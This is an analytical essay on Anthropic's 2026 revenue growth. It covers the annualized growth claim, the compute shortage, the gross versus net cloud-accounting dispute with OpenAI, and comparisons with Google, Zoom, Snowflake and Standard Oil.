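Amodei was speaking about the first quarter of 2026 only. According to CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, his words were "if you were to annualize it, 80x growth per year in revenue and usage". Annualizing a quarter's growth means assuming that three more quarters like it will follow, so the quarter's growth multiple is raised to the fourth power:

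annualized growth = (growth over the quarter)⁴

If revenue triples in a quarter, its annualized growth is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81-fold. Amodei's 80-fold figure therefore means that revenue roughly tripled between the start of January and the end of March, which would take the run rate from $9 billion to about $27 billion. Six more days of growth at March's pace would have brought it to more than $29 billion, which is consistent with the April 6 announcement.

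The calculation works for the run rate but not for Anthropic's reported revenue. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) puts revenue for the first quarter at $4.7 billion, compared with about $2.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That is growth of about 2.2-fold, or roughly 25-fold when annualized. This growth figure is based on the averages of consecutive quarters, whereas Amodei was evidently comparing the end of the quarter with its beginning. His statement also covered usage, but Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check that part.

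Annualizing quarterly growth by raising it to the fourth power also magnifies any error in it. If the Christmas lull made the December run rate a tenth too low, the true growth over the quarter was 2.7-fold instead of threefold, and the annualized figure falls from 80-fold to 53-fold.

Fortune (2026) and Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) both reported the statement as a rate for the first quarter. But the New York Times headline, which Parekh quoted in *AI*, was "Anthropic's C.E.O. Says It Could Grow by 80 Times This Year". Growing 80-fold over the whole year would have meant a run rate of $720 billion by the end of December. Amodei did not predict this, and said he hoped the pace would not continue because it was too hard to handle. He said he would prefer "a mere 10x".

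The top of Anthropic's planning range was tenfold growth a year, or 1.78-fold a quarter, which implied a run rate of about $16 billion at the end of March. The actual run rate was about $27 billion, 1.7 times that. VentureBeat wrote that growth had exceeded the company's forecasts by a factor of eight. This is true of the annual growth rates, but the run rate would have reached eight times the forecast only if both rates had continued for a full year.

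Amodei said Anthropic had prepared for a range of outcomes, from growing only a little to growing tenfold. The December 2025 forecast of a $32 billion run rate at the end of 2026 fell well inside that range.

### The computing shortage

Demand at 1.7 times the top of the plan caused a shortage because Anthropic could not quickly rent more computers. Data centers take a long time to build, and customers reserve their capacity well in advance. The head of one cloud company said the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew (2026).

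Anthropic had deliberately been cautious about buying computing capacity. Amodei reasoned that losing some customers for a while is better than going bankrupt after overestimating demand, according to Tech Brew. Buying too little would lose Anthropic sales, but buying too much might leave it unable to pay its suppliers. Its computing contracts run for years and include minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, Fried notes, while many of its customers can leave at any time. OpenAI had bought more aggressively and called Anthropic's choice a "strategic misstep", GeekWire reported in April.

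For two weeks in March, Anthropic doubled usage limits on most plans outside 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern Time on weekdays. *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* presented this as a special offer, but the excluded hours are when office workers in both Europe and the eastern United States are at their desks. This suggests that Anthropic was short of capacity mainly at busy times and still had some to spare at night and on weekends.

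According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal reported in April that Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time, compared with an industry standard of 99.99%. In a 30-day month, that means about seven and a half hours of downtime instead of about four minutes. The company was losing some business customers to OpenAI as a result.

Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector, found 51 days of major disruption across four AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of them, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. This measure probably exaggerates how much worse Claude was than its competitors. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its own median number of reports. A fast-growing service has many more users to report problems at the end of the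 period than on its median day, so it passes that threshold more easily.

Users also complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that some users and competitors had accused Anthropic of weakening its models to save computing power. Anthropic denied degrading its models to serve demand. Later that month, it published an analysis showing that three bugs had affected Claude Code since March 4 and that its internal tests had missed them, according to VentureBeat. These bugs, rather than deliberate weakening, explain at least some of the complaints.

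Other AI companies were short of computing capacity too, so Anthropic was looking for more at the same time as its competitors. OpenAI closed its video app Sora to free up computers for coding and business products, and one index of AI chip rental prices had risen by 48%, according to The Decoder. In China, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI suffered outages, rationed their services and raised prices, Caixin Global reported.

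It signed three large deals in the space of a month:

| Announced | Partner | Capacity | When it becomes available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 6 | Google and Broadcom | Several gigawatts | From 2027 |
| April 20 | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| May 6 | SpaceX | Over 300 megawatts | Within a month |

The SpaceX deal was the smallest of the three but brought the quickest relief. It gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that Elon Musk's xAI had built for its own models, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. On the same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code on its paid plans, stopped reducing them at peak times for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the increases to this deal and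 the other recent ones.

The shortage must have held revenue down, but the published figures aren't enough to estimate by how much. Downtime of about 1% costs at most about 1% of usage fees, and less if customers run their jobs later. Limits on subscribers reduce how much they use Claude but not their monthly fee, and some subscribers buy extra usage when they reach a limit. The API limits and the customers who left for OpenAI could have cost Anthropic far more. Some of the demand from March and April probably turned into revenue only after the new capacity arrived, which would make revenue grow more slowly than demand in the spring and faster than demand afterwards.

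### One jump or the first of several

You and Bye offer two ways to interpret the acceleration. In the first, coding agents crossed a threshold once, and a large group of customers adopted them within a few months. Growth then slows as fewer potential customers remain. They cite OpenAI's growth after ChatGPT as a precedent. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT became popular, and reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2023. Its growth slowed to about threefold in 2024.

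In the second interpretation, coding agents are one of several such thresholds. Adoption of a new product often follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. If a new S-curve begins before the last one has flattened, total revenue can keep growing quickly for years. You and Bye suggest that the next thresholds might be agents that can carry out large projects, or agents that automate office work outside programming.

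The difference depends on whether revenue grows because more people adopt existing models or because the models improve. Adoption slows after a few years, once most people who want a product have it. Models can keep improving for longer, but this keeps revenue growing only if each better model creates new demand instead of taking over the previous model's work.

Revenue data from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the jump in early 2026 was mostly specific to Anthropic. You and Bye put their combined run rate at about $30 billion at the start of the year and $55 billion at the end of March. Anthropic accounted for about $18 billion of that increase. This leaves about $7 billion for OpenAI, or growth of a third in one quarter, close to its previous pace. A general improvement in AI capabilities should have increased revenue from OpenAI's coding agent too, so Anthropic's lead in coding seems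 to have mattered as much as the capability threshold itself. However, these are differences between rounded figures from press reports, and You and Bye warn against taking such calculations literally.

Later results don't yet favor one interpretation. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but either a single jump or a gap between two S-curves would produce a slowdown at about that time. Anthropic said in February that Claude was finding new uses in finance, sales, cybersecurity and science, but it didn't publish revenue for any of them. Those figures would be the most useful evidence, because they would show whether revenue from other kinds of work was starting to grow as coding revenue had.

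The ChatGPT precedent gives some support to the second interpretation. After OpenAI's growth slowed in 2024, the combined revenue of the two companies grew faster again, more than fourfold in 2025 and 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. This was the industry's second surge, but two surges are too few to predict when a third might come or how large it would be.

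## Whether Anthropic had passed OpenAI: the dispute over cloud sales

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion. The OpenAI figure comes from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors. By April 2026, OpenAI's run rate was $24 billion to $25 billion, so Anthropic's announcement of a run rate above $30 billion appeared to put it ahead for the first time. If Anthropic grew steadily between its March and April figures, it passed OpenAI between about March 21 and March 24, more than four months before the central date in Epoch AI's projection.

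OpenAI's figure is less certain than Anthropic's because it comes from press reports. News outlets gave the lower number in April. The higher one, $25 billion, comes from subtracting Anthropic's $30 billion from You and Bye's figure of $55 billion for both companies at the end of March.

### The memo of April 12

On April 12, six days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent employees a strategy memo, which the technology news site The Verge obtained. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*, Dresser wrote that Anthropic used "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is" and put the overstatement at about $8 billion. By that estimate, Anthropic's run rate would be about $22 billion, lower than OpenAI's.

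Dresser objected that Anthropic was "grossing up" its revenue-sharing agreements with Amazon and Google by counting their share of cloud sales as its own revenue. She acknowledged that Anthropic's strength in coding had given it a significant lead among business customers.

Anthropic had no immediate comment, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a reason to want the larger number. Dresser said that OpenAI's figures were closer to the standard for a public company. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, disagreed with both sides. He said that "neither is reporting on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit", a reference to the four largest accounting firms, in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. (The same article gives Anthropic's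 run rate as $8 billion, apparently confusing the alleged overstatement with the total.)

### One sale under two methods

Suppose a company buys $100 of Claude usage through Amazon's Bedrock. Amazon keeps $30 and passes $70 to Anthropic, which spends $40 on computing to serve the customer. These amounts are invented, but any such sale follows the same steps.

| | Gross accounting | Net accounting |
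| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Amazon keeps | $30 | $30 |
| **Anthropic's revenue** | **$100** | **$70** |
| Amazon's share, as an expense | $30 | – |
| Computing | $40 | $40 |
| Anthropic's profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 43% |

Anthropic has the same cash and profit either way, but gross accounting makes its revenue look larger and its profit margin look smaller.

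According to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026), Anthropic records the cloud companies' share of sales as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI uses the net method for sales through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Patience estimates that when a customer spends $1 on OpenAI's models through a cloud partner, OpenAI receives about 20 cents and counts only that as revenue. The same dollar spent on Claude would add a full dollar to Anthropic's revenue.

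### Principal or agent

Under the US revenue standard, ASC 606, the method a company must use depends on whether it is the principal or an agent in the sale. A principal controls the product or service before it reaches the customer, and records the full price as revenue. An agent arranges for another company to provide it, and records only a fee. A supermarket that buys milk and resells it is a principal, while a website that books hotel rooms for a commission is usually an agent.

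Control can be hard to judge when a service passes through several companies, so the standard lists three signs of it:

- The company is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer was promised.
- It bears the risk of paying for goods or capacity that no customer ends up buying.
- It can set the price.

None of these alone settles who has control, so accountants have to weigh them against the terms of each contract.

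How an AI company should record a cloud sale depends on whether the cloud company is selling on its behalf or buying its service and reselling it as the cloud company's own. If Anthropic sets the price of Claude on Bedrock and is responsible for fixing the model when it fails, Amazon looks like a sales agent, and Anthropic should record the customer's full payment as revenue. If Microsoft runs OpenAI's models as an Azure product, sets the price and answers to the customer, Microsoft is the principal, and OpenAI's revenue is whatever Microsoft pays it. Two AI companies can therefore record similar sales differently under the same rule because their contracts differ, though identical contracts should in principle lead to the same treatment.

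Following this test, Anthropic regards itself as the primary provider and the cloud companies as distribution channels, according to Patience, who considers both companies' positions defensible. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). This favors Anthropic's view because it bears a large risk if demand for Claude falls short, but the commitment doesn't show who pays for the particular computers that serve Bedrock customers.

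When Patience wrote in June, it was unclear whether Anthropic's public accounts would use the same gross method as its run rates. The S-1, which is held to stricter standards than the funding announcements Rolfes was criticizing, indicates that they do. It reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion. If the run rate grew steadily between the published figures for April, May and July, revenue for the quarter should have been about $10.5 billion on the gross method, or $7.7 billion after subtracting the 27% that Dresser's estimate implies.

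OpenAI may soon face the same question about its own sales. In the same memo, Dresser described demand from OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon as "frankly staggering" and said she wanted to build it into a large sales channel. Because the test applies to each contract separately, OpenAI could record some cloud sales gross and others net.

### When Anthropic led under either method

Dresser's $8 billion is 27% of the $30 billion run rate she was disputing. Subtracting 27% from Anthropic's later figures gives a rough idea of how long the two companies' ranking depended on the accounting method.

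| Date | Anthropic, gross | Anthropic, less 27% | OpenAI | Ahead after the adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion | $22 billion | $24–25 billion | OpenAI |
| Late May | $47 billion | $34 billion | $29–30 billion (estimate) | Anthropic |
| End of July | $65 billion | $48 billion | $40 billion (August) | Anthropic |
| End of October | $81 billion | $59 billion | about $50 billion | Anthropic |

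The July comparison uses figures from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*. Anthropic's figure came from a Bloomberg report, and OpenAI's figure of $40 billion came from an internal message by co-founder Greg Brockman in August. The August figure slightly favors OpenAI because it includes a few more weeks of growth.

OpenAI's figure for May is an estimate that assumes steady growth from early April to mid-August. It could be off by several billion dollars, but probably not by enough to put OpenAI ahead. To exceed Anthropic's adjusted $34 billion in late May, OpenAI would have had to grow by about 40% in less than seven weeks, then slow to less than 20% over the eleven weeks or so to mid-August.

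On these figures, Anthropic's adjusted run rate passed OpenAI's in late April or early May, so the choice of accounting method changes the date by five or six weeks. By her own estimate, Dresser was right that OpenAI was still ahead when she sent the memo, but that probably stopped being true within a month.

The delay is short because Anthropic was growing quickly. If an accounting change cuts a company's reported revenue by 27%, the company has to grow by 36% to get back to where it was. At Anthropic's average pace in early 2026, growing that much took about 25 days. Passing OpenAI took somewhat longer because OpenAI was growing too.

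### How reliable the 27% is

The adjustment is an estimate by OpenAI, a competitor that is not a party to Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google. OpenAI may have some idea of the usual terms from negotiating its own deal with Amazon. The reported criticism also leaves out Microsoft, which sells Claude too.

The adjustment would have to be considerably larger to put OpenAI back in front. In late May, at the end of July and at the end of October, it would have taken a deduction of about 38% to make the two companies equal. (The percentage is the same each time because Anthropic's run rate stayed at about 1.6 times OpenAI's.)

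A deduction of 38% is conceivable. EconoTimes, citing the S-1, reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. If the cloud companies' share was 27% of all revenue, they kept about 56 cents of each dollar customers spent there. On Patience's estimate, OpenAI's cloud partner keeps about 80 cents. If Anthropic's partners also kept 80 cents, the deduction would be 38%, and Anthropic's apparent lead would disappear.

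Anthropic's costs make such a large share unlikely. In the second quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure took 48% of its revenue (the match with the marketplace figure is a coincidence), and 8% was operating profit, according to figures in Rijo. That leaves 44%, or about $5 billion, to cover everything else, including the cloud companies' share. The two possible deductions would have divided the $5 billion as follows:

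| Cloud companies' share of all revenue | Paid to cloud companies | Left for all other costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27% | $3.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 38% | $4.4 billion | $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's stock-based pay was $2.2 billion in the first half of the year, or $1.1 billion a quarter if it was spread evenly. If the cloud companies' share had been 38%, Anthropic would have had less than that left for all other costs. A 27% share would have left about $0.9 billion, after stock-based pay, for the salaries of around 5,300 employees and other expenses. That is possible, but a much higher share is not likely, so 27% is probably near the top of the plausible range for that quarter, and Anthropic's lead was probably real under net accounting too. This check would fail if Anthropic recorded part of the cloud companies' share as a computing cost instead of a marketing cost.

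The right deduction could also have changed since April. Marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue had risen from 11% in 2023, and if it kept rising after June, a 27% deduction would be too small for October. But if the cloud companies kept 56 cents of each dollar of marketplace sales, marketplaces would have had to supply about 69% of Anthropic's sales for the deduction to reach 38%.

Raising OpenAI's figure instead of lowering Anthropic's also puts the companies on the same basis, but it compares what customers spend on each company's models, whereas Dresser's method compares what each company receives. If OpenAI gets 20 cents of each dollar spent through Azure, every $1 billion it reports from those sales represents $5 billion of customer spending. OpenAI would then have matched Anthropic's $81 billion in October if slightly less than $8 billion of its own $50 billion came through Azure.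 The published run rates don't show how much did, so it is less clear which company led in customer spending than which led in revenue after the cloud companies took their share.

### The effect on growth

The accounting method matters much less for how fast Anthropic grew. Its run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion in early April, a multiple of 3.3. Taking 27% off both figures gives $6.6 billion and $22 billion, but the multiple stays the same, as it would for any fixed percentage.

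The percentage changed over time because marketplaces supplied a growing share of Anthropic's sales, so growth is slightly slower under net accounting. Reported revenue rose nearly 800-fold, from $41 million in 2023 to an annual pace of $32.6 billion in the first half of 2026. If the cloud companies kept 56 cents of each marketplace dollar throughout, net revenue rose about 620-fold. Over 33 months, that difference lengthens the average doubling time only from about 3.4 months to 3.6.

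### OpenAI catches up for a quarter, then stalls

OpenAI was also growing unusually fast for its size. Its run rate tripled in a year, from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026, as You and Bye note. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, OpenAI grew 50%, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, while Anthropic's reported revenue grew 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that Anthropic had "struggled in Q3 relative to OpenAI and others", partly because its models had lost some of their advantage in practical use.

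OpenAI did not sustain that pace in the autumn. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so it can't explain the whole pause. Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising sales were "scaling rapidly".

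The $50 billion was about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. If OpenAI had reached that target, its run rate would have been slightly above Anthropic's October figure after the 27% deduction, though OpenAI's figure is from a month later. Anthropic's lead under net accounting in late 2026 was therefore due partly to OpenAI's weak autumn and partly to its own growth.

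Even if both companies counted cloud sales the same way, their run rates might not be fully comparable. The method Landymore describes for OpenAI resembles Anthropic's, adding subscription income for a recent period to a yearly projection of usage. But OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate, and using a different period could affect the result when sales are changing quickly.

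The dispute over cloud sales doesn't affect operating results, since gross and net accounting give the same profit. The companies were much further apart on that measure. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, according to Landymore, and Anthropic had one of $567 million.

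## The Axios claim of April 2026 and the companies it named

On April 13, 2026, a week after Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion, Jim VandeHei of Axios wrote that he had looked for any company, in any industry or era, that had "scaled organic revenue this quickly at this level as Anthropic". He reported, "Couldn't find one. Not in tech. Not in oil. Not in wartime manufacturing." He did not say which companies he had checked or what size counted as "this level". He opened with "I have no clue if there's an AI bubble", so his claim was about sales up to that point, not whether they would last.

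Axios published the text in two nearly identical versions, one on its website under the headline "Anthropic's unprecedented growth" and the other in the newsletter *Axios Pro Rata* (VandeHei, 2026). Unlike both versions, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an April 29 column by VandeHei and Allen, calls Anthropic "the fastest-growing company in the history of American business". It adds that no company in any era had grown as fast from such a base.

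The later version is a much stronger claim. VandeHei first reported that a search had found no comparable case, and sixteen days later he and Allen stated as fact that none existed. "Fastest-growing" is also wrong if it ignores size, since a startup that goes from $10,000 to $10 million in a year has grown a thousandfold. The claim only makes sense for companies that were already large.

VandeHei set aside growth from acquisitions and government contracts, writing that many of America's biggest companies had grown in those ways, while Anthropic had "customers lining up to buy". Leaving out acquisitions is standard, because a company that buys a competitor immediately adds the competitor's sales to its own. Doing so barely changes Anthropic's growth, since Bun, the software company it bought in December 2025, had almost no revenue. Leaving out government contracts is less common, because governments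 are customers too. It also makes "not in wartime manufacturing" hard to interpret, since wartime manufacturers sold mostly to governments.

Rogé Karma made a similar claim in The Atlantic, calling Anthropic "possibly the fastest-growing business in the history of capitalism" and saying its revenue was rising much faster than Zoom's in the pandemic, Google's in the early 2000s or Standard Oil's in the Gilded Age. VandeHei had made the same three comparisons, so Karma's article may not independently support the claim. Karma added that if the growth rate held, Anthropic would be taking in more money than any other company by early 2027. The arithmetic is right, since a run rate of $30 billion that doubles every 55 days would pass $700 billion, roughly the annual sales of Walmart or Amazon, in a little over eight months. That result is a good reason to doubt that the growth rate could hold.

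### Run rates beside annual revenue

VandeHei compared Anthropic's run rate with other companies' annual revenue, which makes Anthropic look larger. Anthropic later published figures that let us estimate by how much. Its revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025, including $376 million in the first quarter, according to Parekh, and $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. Its revenue over the twelve months to the end of March 2026 was therefore about $8.9 billion (4.585 − 0.376 + 4.731).

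The same calculation can be done for two of the other companies by multiplying the last quarter's revenue by four to get a run rate. Google had revenue of $1.919 billion in the last quarter of 2005, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google Releases Q4 2005 Earnings*, which gives a run rate of about $7.7 billion. The video-calling company Zoom (2021) reported $882.5 million for the quarter that ended in January 2021, which gives a run rate of about $3.5 billion.

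| Company | Run rate | Revenue over the latest twelve months | Run rate divided by revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, early April 2026 | $30 billion | $8.9 billion | 3.4 |
| Google, end of 2005 | $7.7 billion | $6.1 billion | 1.3 |
| Zoom, January 2021 | $3.5 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.3 |

Using a run rate more than triples Anthropic's apparent size, but would increase Zoom's by only about a third and Google's by a quarter. By mixing the two measures, VandeHei makes Anthropic look about two and a half times as large, relative to these companies, as it would if he had used the same measure for all of them.

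The mismatch distorts growth multiples less than dollar amounts, but VandeHei's comparison with Google was in dollars.

### Google from 2002 to 2005

VandeHei described Google's rise from about $400 million to $6 billion between 2002 and 2005 as the previous "fastest ever" organic growth. Google's revenue was $439.5 million in 2002 and $6.14 billion in 2005, so his figures are accurate. Almost all of that revenue came from search advertising, which Google sold by auction and charged for by the click.

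He then wrote that Anthropic had covered "nearly four times more ground" in one quarter than Google had in three years. He must have compared the dollars each company added. Anthropic's run rate rose by $21 billion, from $9 billion to $30 billion, which is 3.75 times the $5.6 billion increase in Google's revenue on his rounded figures.

That ratio depends heavily on the measure used. US consumer prices were about 80% higher in early 2026 than in 2002, and about two-thirds higher than in 2005. In 2026 dollars, Google's revenue rose from about $0.8 billion in 2002 to $10.3 billion in 2005.

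| Measure | Added by Google in three years | Added by Anthropic in one quarter | Anthropic divided by Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VandeHei's figures | $5.6 billion | $21 billion | 3.8 |
| The same, in 2026 dollars | $9.5 billion | $21 billion | 2.2 |
| Run rates for both | up to $7.2 billion | $21 billion | at least 2.9 |
| Run rates for both, in 2026 dollars | up to $12 billion | $21 billion | at least 1.7 |
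| Twelve-month revenue for both | $5.7 billion | $4.4 billion | 0.8 |

(The run-rate rows give upper limits for Google because they start from its average pace in 2002. Google was growing, so its pace at the end of that year was higher and it added somewhat less.)

The last row understates Anthropic's growth. Twelve-month revenue barely reflects a jump as recent as Anthropic's, because three of its four quarters stay the same from one quarter to the next. The fairest comparison uses run rates for both companies and adjusts for inflation. By that measure, Anthropic added at least 1.7 times as much in a quarter as Google did in three years, which is still remarkable but less than half of what VandeHei claimed.

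Measuring growth in dollars favors companies that are already large. A company that goes from $100 billion to $121 billion also adds $21 billion, but it grows only 21%. Google's revenue grew 14-fold over the three years, a larger multiple than the 3.3-fold growth in Anthropic's run rate in the quarter, but over a period twelve times as long. Google's compound growth rate was about 25% a quarter, compared with 233% for Anthropic.

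Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, close to Google's in 2002, though only about half as much after adjusting for inflation. Google's revenue took three years to grow 14-fold. Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months had grown by the same multiple by about the end of January 2026, after roughly 13 months. Using reported revenue for both companies, Anthropic grew nearly three times as fast as Google.

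### Zoom in the pandemic

Zoom came into everyday use for meetings in 2020, when offices and schools closed. VandeHei wrote that Zoom had roughly quadrupled its revenue and that Anthropic was "crushing that rate on a far bigger base".

Zoom's revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2021 was $2.65 billion, up 326% from about $622 million the year before. That is 4.26 times as much, so "roughly 4x" is correct, if slightly low. Revenue in the final quarter was 4.7 times that of the same quarter a year earlier.

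A year before VandeHei wrote, Anthropic started from almost the same revenue as Zoom had. It earned between $0.70 billion and $0.74 billion in the twelve months to March 2025. (The exact amount depends on how its 2024 revenue was spread over the year. Cape Fear Advisors give $197 million for the last quarter, which leaves $189 million for the other three.) Over the next twelve months it earned $8.9 billion, about 12 times as much. On the same measure, Anthropic's growth multiple for the year was almost three times Zoom's.

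VandeHei's claim of a "far bigger base" is true only of Anthropic's growth in the first months of 2026. Anthropic began that year with a run rate of $9 billion, compared with about $750 million for Zoom as the pandemic began. But Anthropic's growth during 2025 started from $386 million of annual revenue, less than Zoom had.

The two companies' growth rates were much closer over a single quarter. Zoom's revenue doubled from $328 million to $664 million between the quarters ending in April and July 2020. Anthropic's rose by a factor of 2.3, from $2.04 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The filing puts the earlier quarter slightly below the $2.1 billion that Williams reported. Anthropic's multiple was only a little higher than Zoom's at its peak, but Anthropic started the period with about six times as much quarterly revenue.

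Zoom's surge was shorter. After doubling in that one quarter, its revenue grew only 17% in the next. Zoom (2022) reported growth of 55% for the following fiscal year, but only 21% year over year in that year's last quarter. Most people who needed video calls had started using them within a few months, leaving Zoom few new customers to find. Anthropic had already grown about tenfold a year for two years before its run rate tripled in early 2026, and no comparable outside shock had forced customers to buy.

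### Snowflake's first $1 billion

Snowflake sells software for storing and analyzing company data in the cloud and, like Anthropic, charges mostly by use. VandeHei called it the modern benchmark for growth in sales to businesses. He wrote that Snowflake had a run rate of more than $400 million and was growing by more than 100% when it went public, and that it "still took a decade to reach $1 billion", while Anthropic took three years.

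The figures for Snowflake's IPO are right. The company went public in September 2020. Its revenue in the last quarter before that was $133 million, or $532 million annualized. That quarter's revenue was up 121% from a year earlier.

"A decade" is rounded up for Snowflake. Its founders started the company in July 2012, and nine years later, in the quarter that ended in July 2021, its revenue reached $272 million, a run rate of $1.09 billion. Its first fiscal year with revenue above $1 billion ended six months after that.

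VandeHei's "three years" for Anthropic doesn't match either obvious starting point. The company's run rate reached $1 billion around New Year 2025, almost four years after its founding in 2021 and about 21 months after Claude launched in March 2023.

| Time to a run rate of $1 billion | Snowflake | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the founding of the company | 9 years | almost 4 years |
| From the product's general release | 6 years | under 2 years |

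Anthropic was between two and three and a half times as fast as Snowflake, depending on the starting point. Counting from the founding includes the years each company spent on research before it had anything to sell. Counting from the product's release better measures how quickly customers bought it, although Snowflake had some paying customers before its general release in June 2015.

Companies spend much of the time it takes to reach $1 billion finding their first customers, so that time is a poor measure of growth at scale. A better comparison is how long the companies took to grow from about $435 million to $1.09 billion. Snowflake took 15 months, from the quarter ending in April 2020 to the quarter ending in July 2021. Anthropic took about four and a half months at its average 2024 pace. By this measure Anthropic was about 3.3 times as fast, the same ratio as between VandeHei's decade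 and three years, so the comparison with Snowflake holds.

Snowflake was never a plausible rival for the record. Its revenue was slightly more than doubling each year when it went public, slower than Google's or Zoom's at a similar size. Comparing Anthropic with Snowflake shows that Anthropic grew much faster than a very successful software company, which few people would have disputed.

### Standard Oil and the 34 years

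VandeHei described Standard Oil as the most dominant growth machine in American business history. He wrote that John D. Rockefeller took 34 years to gain near-monopoly control of the oil industry, which he had by 1904, with the help of secret railroad rebates and forced acquisitions.

The 34 years run from 1870, when Rockefeller and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in Ohio, to 1904. They measure how long the company took to control its market. A company can dominate a small industry with modest sales, so this period doesn't show how quickly Standard Oil's revenue grew. The column compares it with Anthropic's revenue growth, though Anthropic did not have a monopoly in April 2026.

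The 34-year figure is too high even if it measures how long Standard Oil took to gain control of the market. The company's share of American refining capacity rose from about 10% in 1870 to about 90% by 1880, and it held most of the market for decades afterward.

A revenue comparison is harder because Standard Oil was a private group of companies for most of this period and did not publish regular accounts. Historians know more about its profits, which became public when the federal government sued to break it up. Its net earnings from 1882 to 1906 totaled about $839 million, an average of $34 million a year. Profits don't allow a comparison with Anthropic, because it lost money over the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives an operating loss of $693 million for those six months. Rijo gives an operating profit of $974 million for the second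 quarter, so the first-quarter loss was about $1.7 billion.

US census figures make a rough estimate of Standard Oil's revenue possible. The products of all American oil refineries were worth about $27 million in 1870, $44 million in 1880 and $175 million in 1904. Multiplying by the company's approximate share of refining gives the following:

| Year | All US refineries | Standard Oil's share | Standard Oil's refined products |
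| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1870 | $27 million | 10% | about $3 million |
| 1880 | $44 million | 90% | about $40 million |
| 1904 | $175 million | 85–90% | about $150 million |

On this estimate, sales grew about 15-fold in the 1870s, doubling about every two and a half years. Most of that growth came from acquisitions, since the whole industry's sales grew by only about 60%. Over the next 24 years, when growth depended mostly on the market, sales grew less than fourfold and took about 12 years to double.

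The estimate leaves out pipelines, foreign operations and the extra money Standard Oil made by distributing its products, so total revenue was higher. Sales of refined products doubled about every six years over the 34 years. Even if actual revenue in 1904 was three times the estimate, the doubling time was still between four and five years. Prices fell by more than a quarter over the period, but adjusting for this shortens the doubling time by only about half a year. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue rose about 112-fold in two years, from $41 million in 2023 to $4.585 billion in 2025.

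VandeHei was therefore right that Anthropic grew faster than Standard Oil, but the 34-year figure is not evidence for it. Standard Oil was larger relative to the economy of its time. Its refined products in 1904 were worth around 0.6% of US economic output, while Anthropic's run rate in April 2026 was about 0.1%.

### Growth from the same size

Three of the four companies have annual accounts that make it possible to compare a single year of growth from a similar starting point, without any run rates:

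| Company | Starting year | Revenue | Revenue a year later | Growth multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 2002 | $440 million | $1.47 billion | 3.3 |
| Zoom | Year to January 2020 | $622 million | $2.65 billion | 4.3 |
| Snowflake | Year to January 2021 | $592 million | $1.22 billion | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | 2024 | $386 million | $4.59 billion | 11.9 |
| Anthropic | Year to March 2025 | about $0.7 billion | $8.9 billion | about 12 |

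Anthropic would still lead by a wide margin after adjusting for inflation or counting its cloud sales net rather than gross. Zoom came closest, with a growth multiple about a third of Anthropic's.

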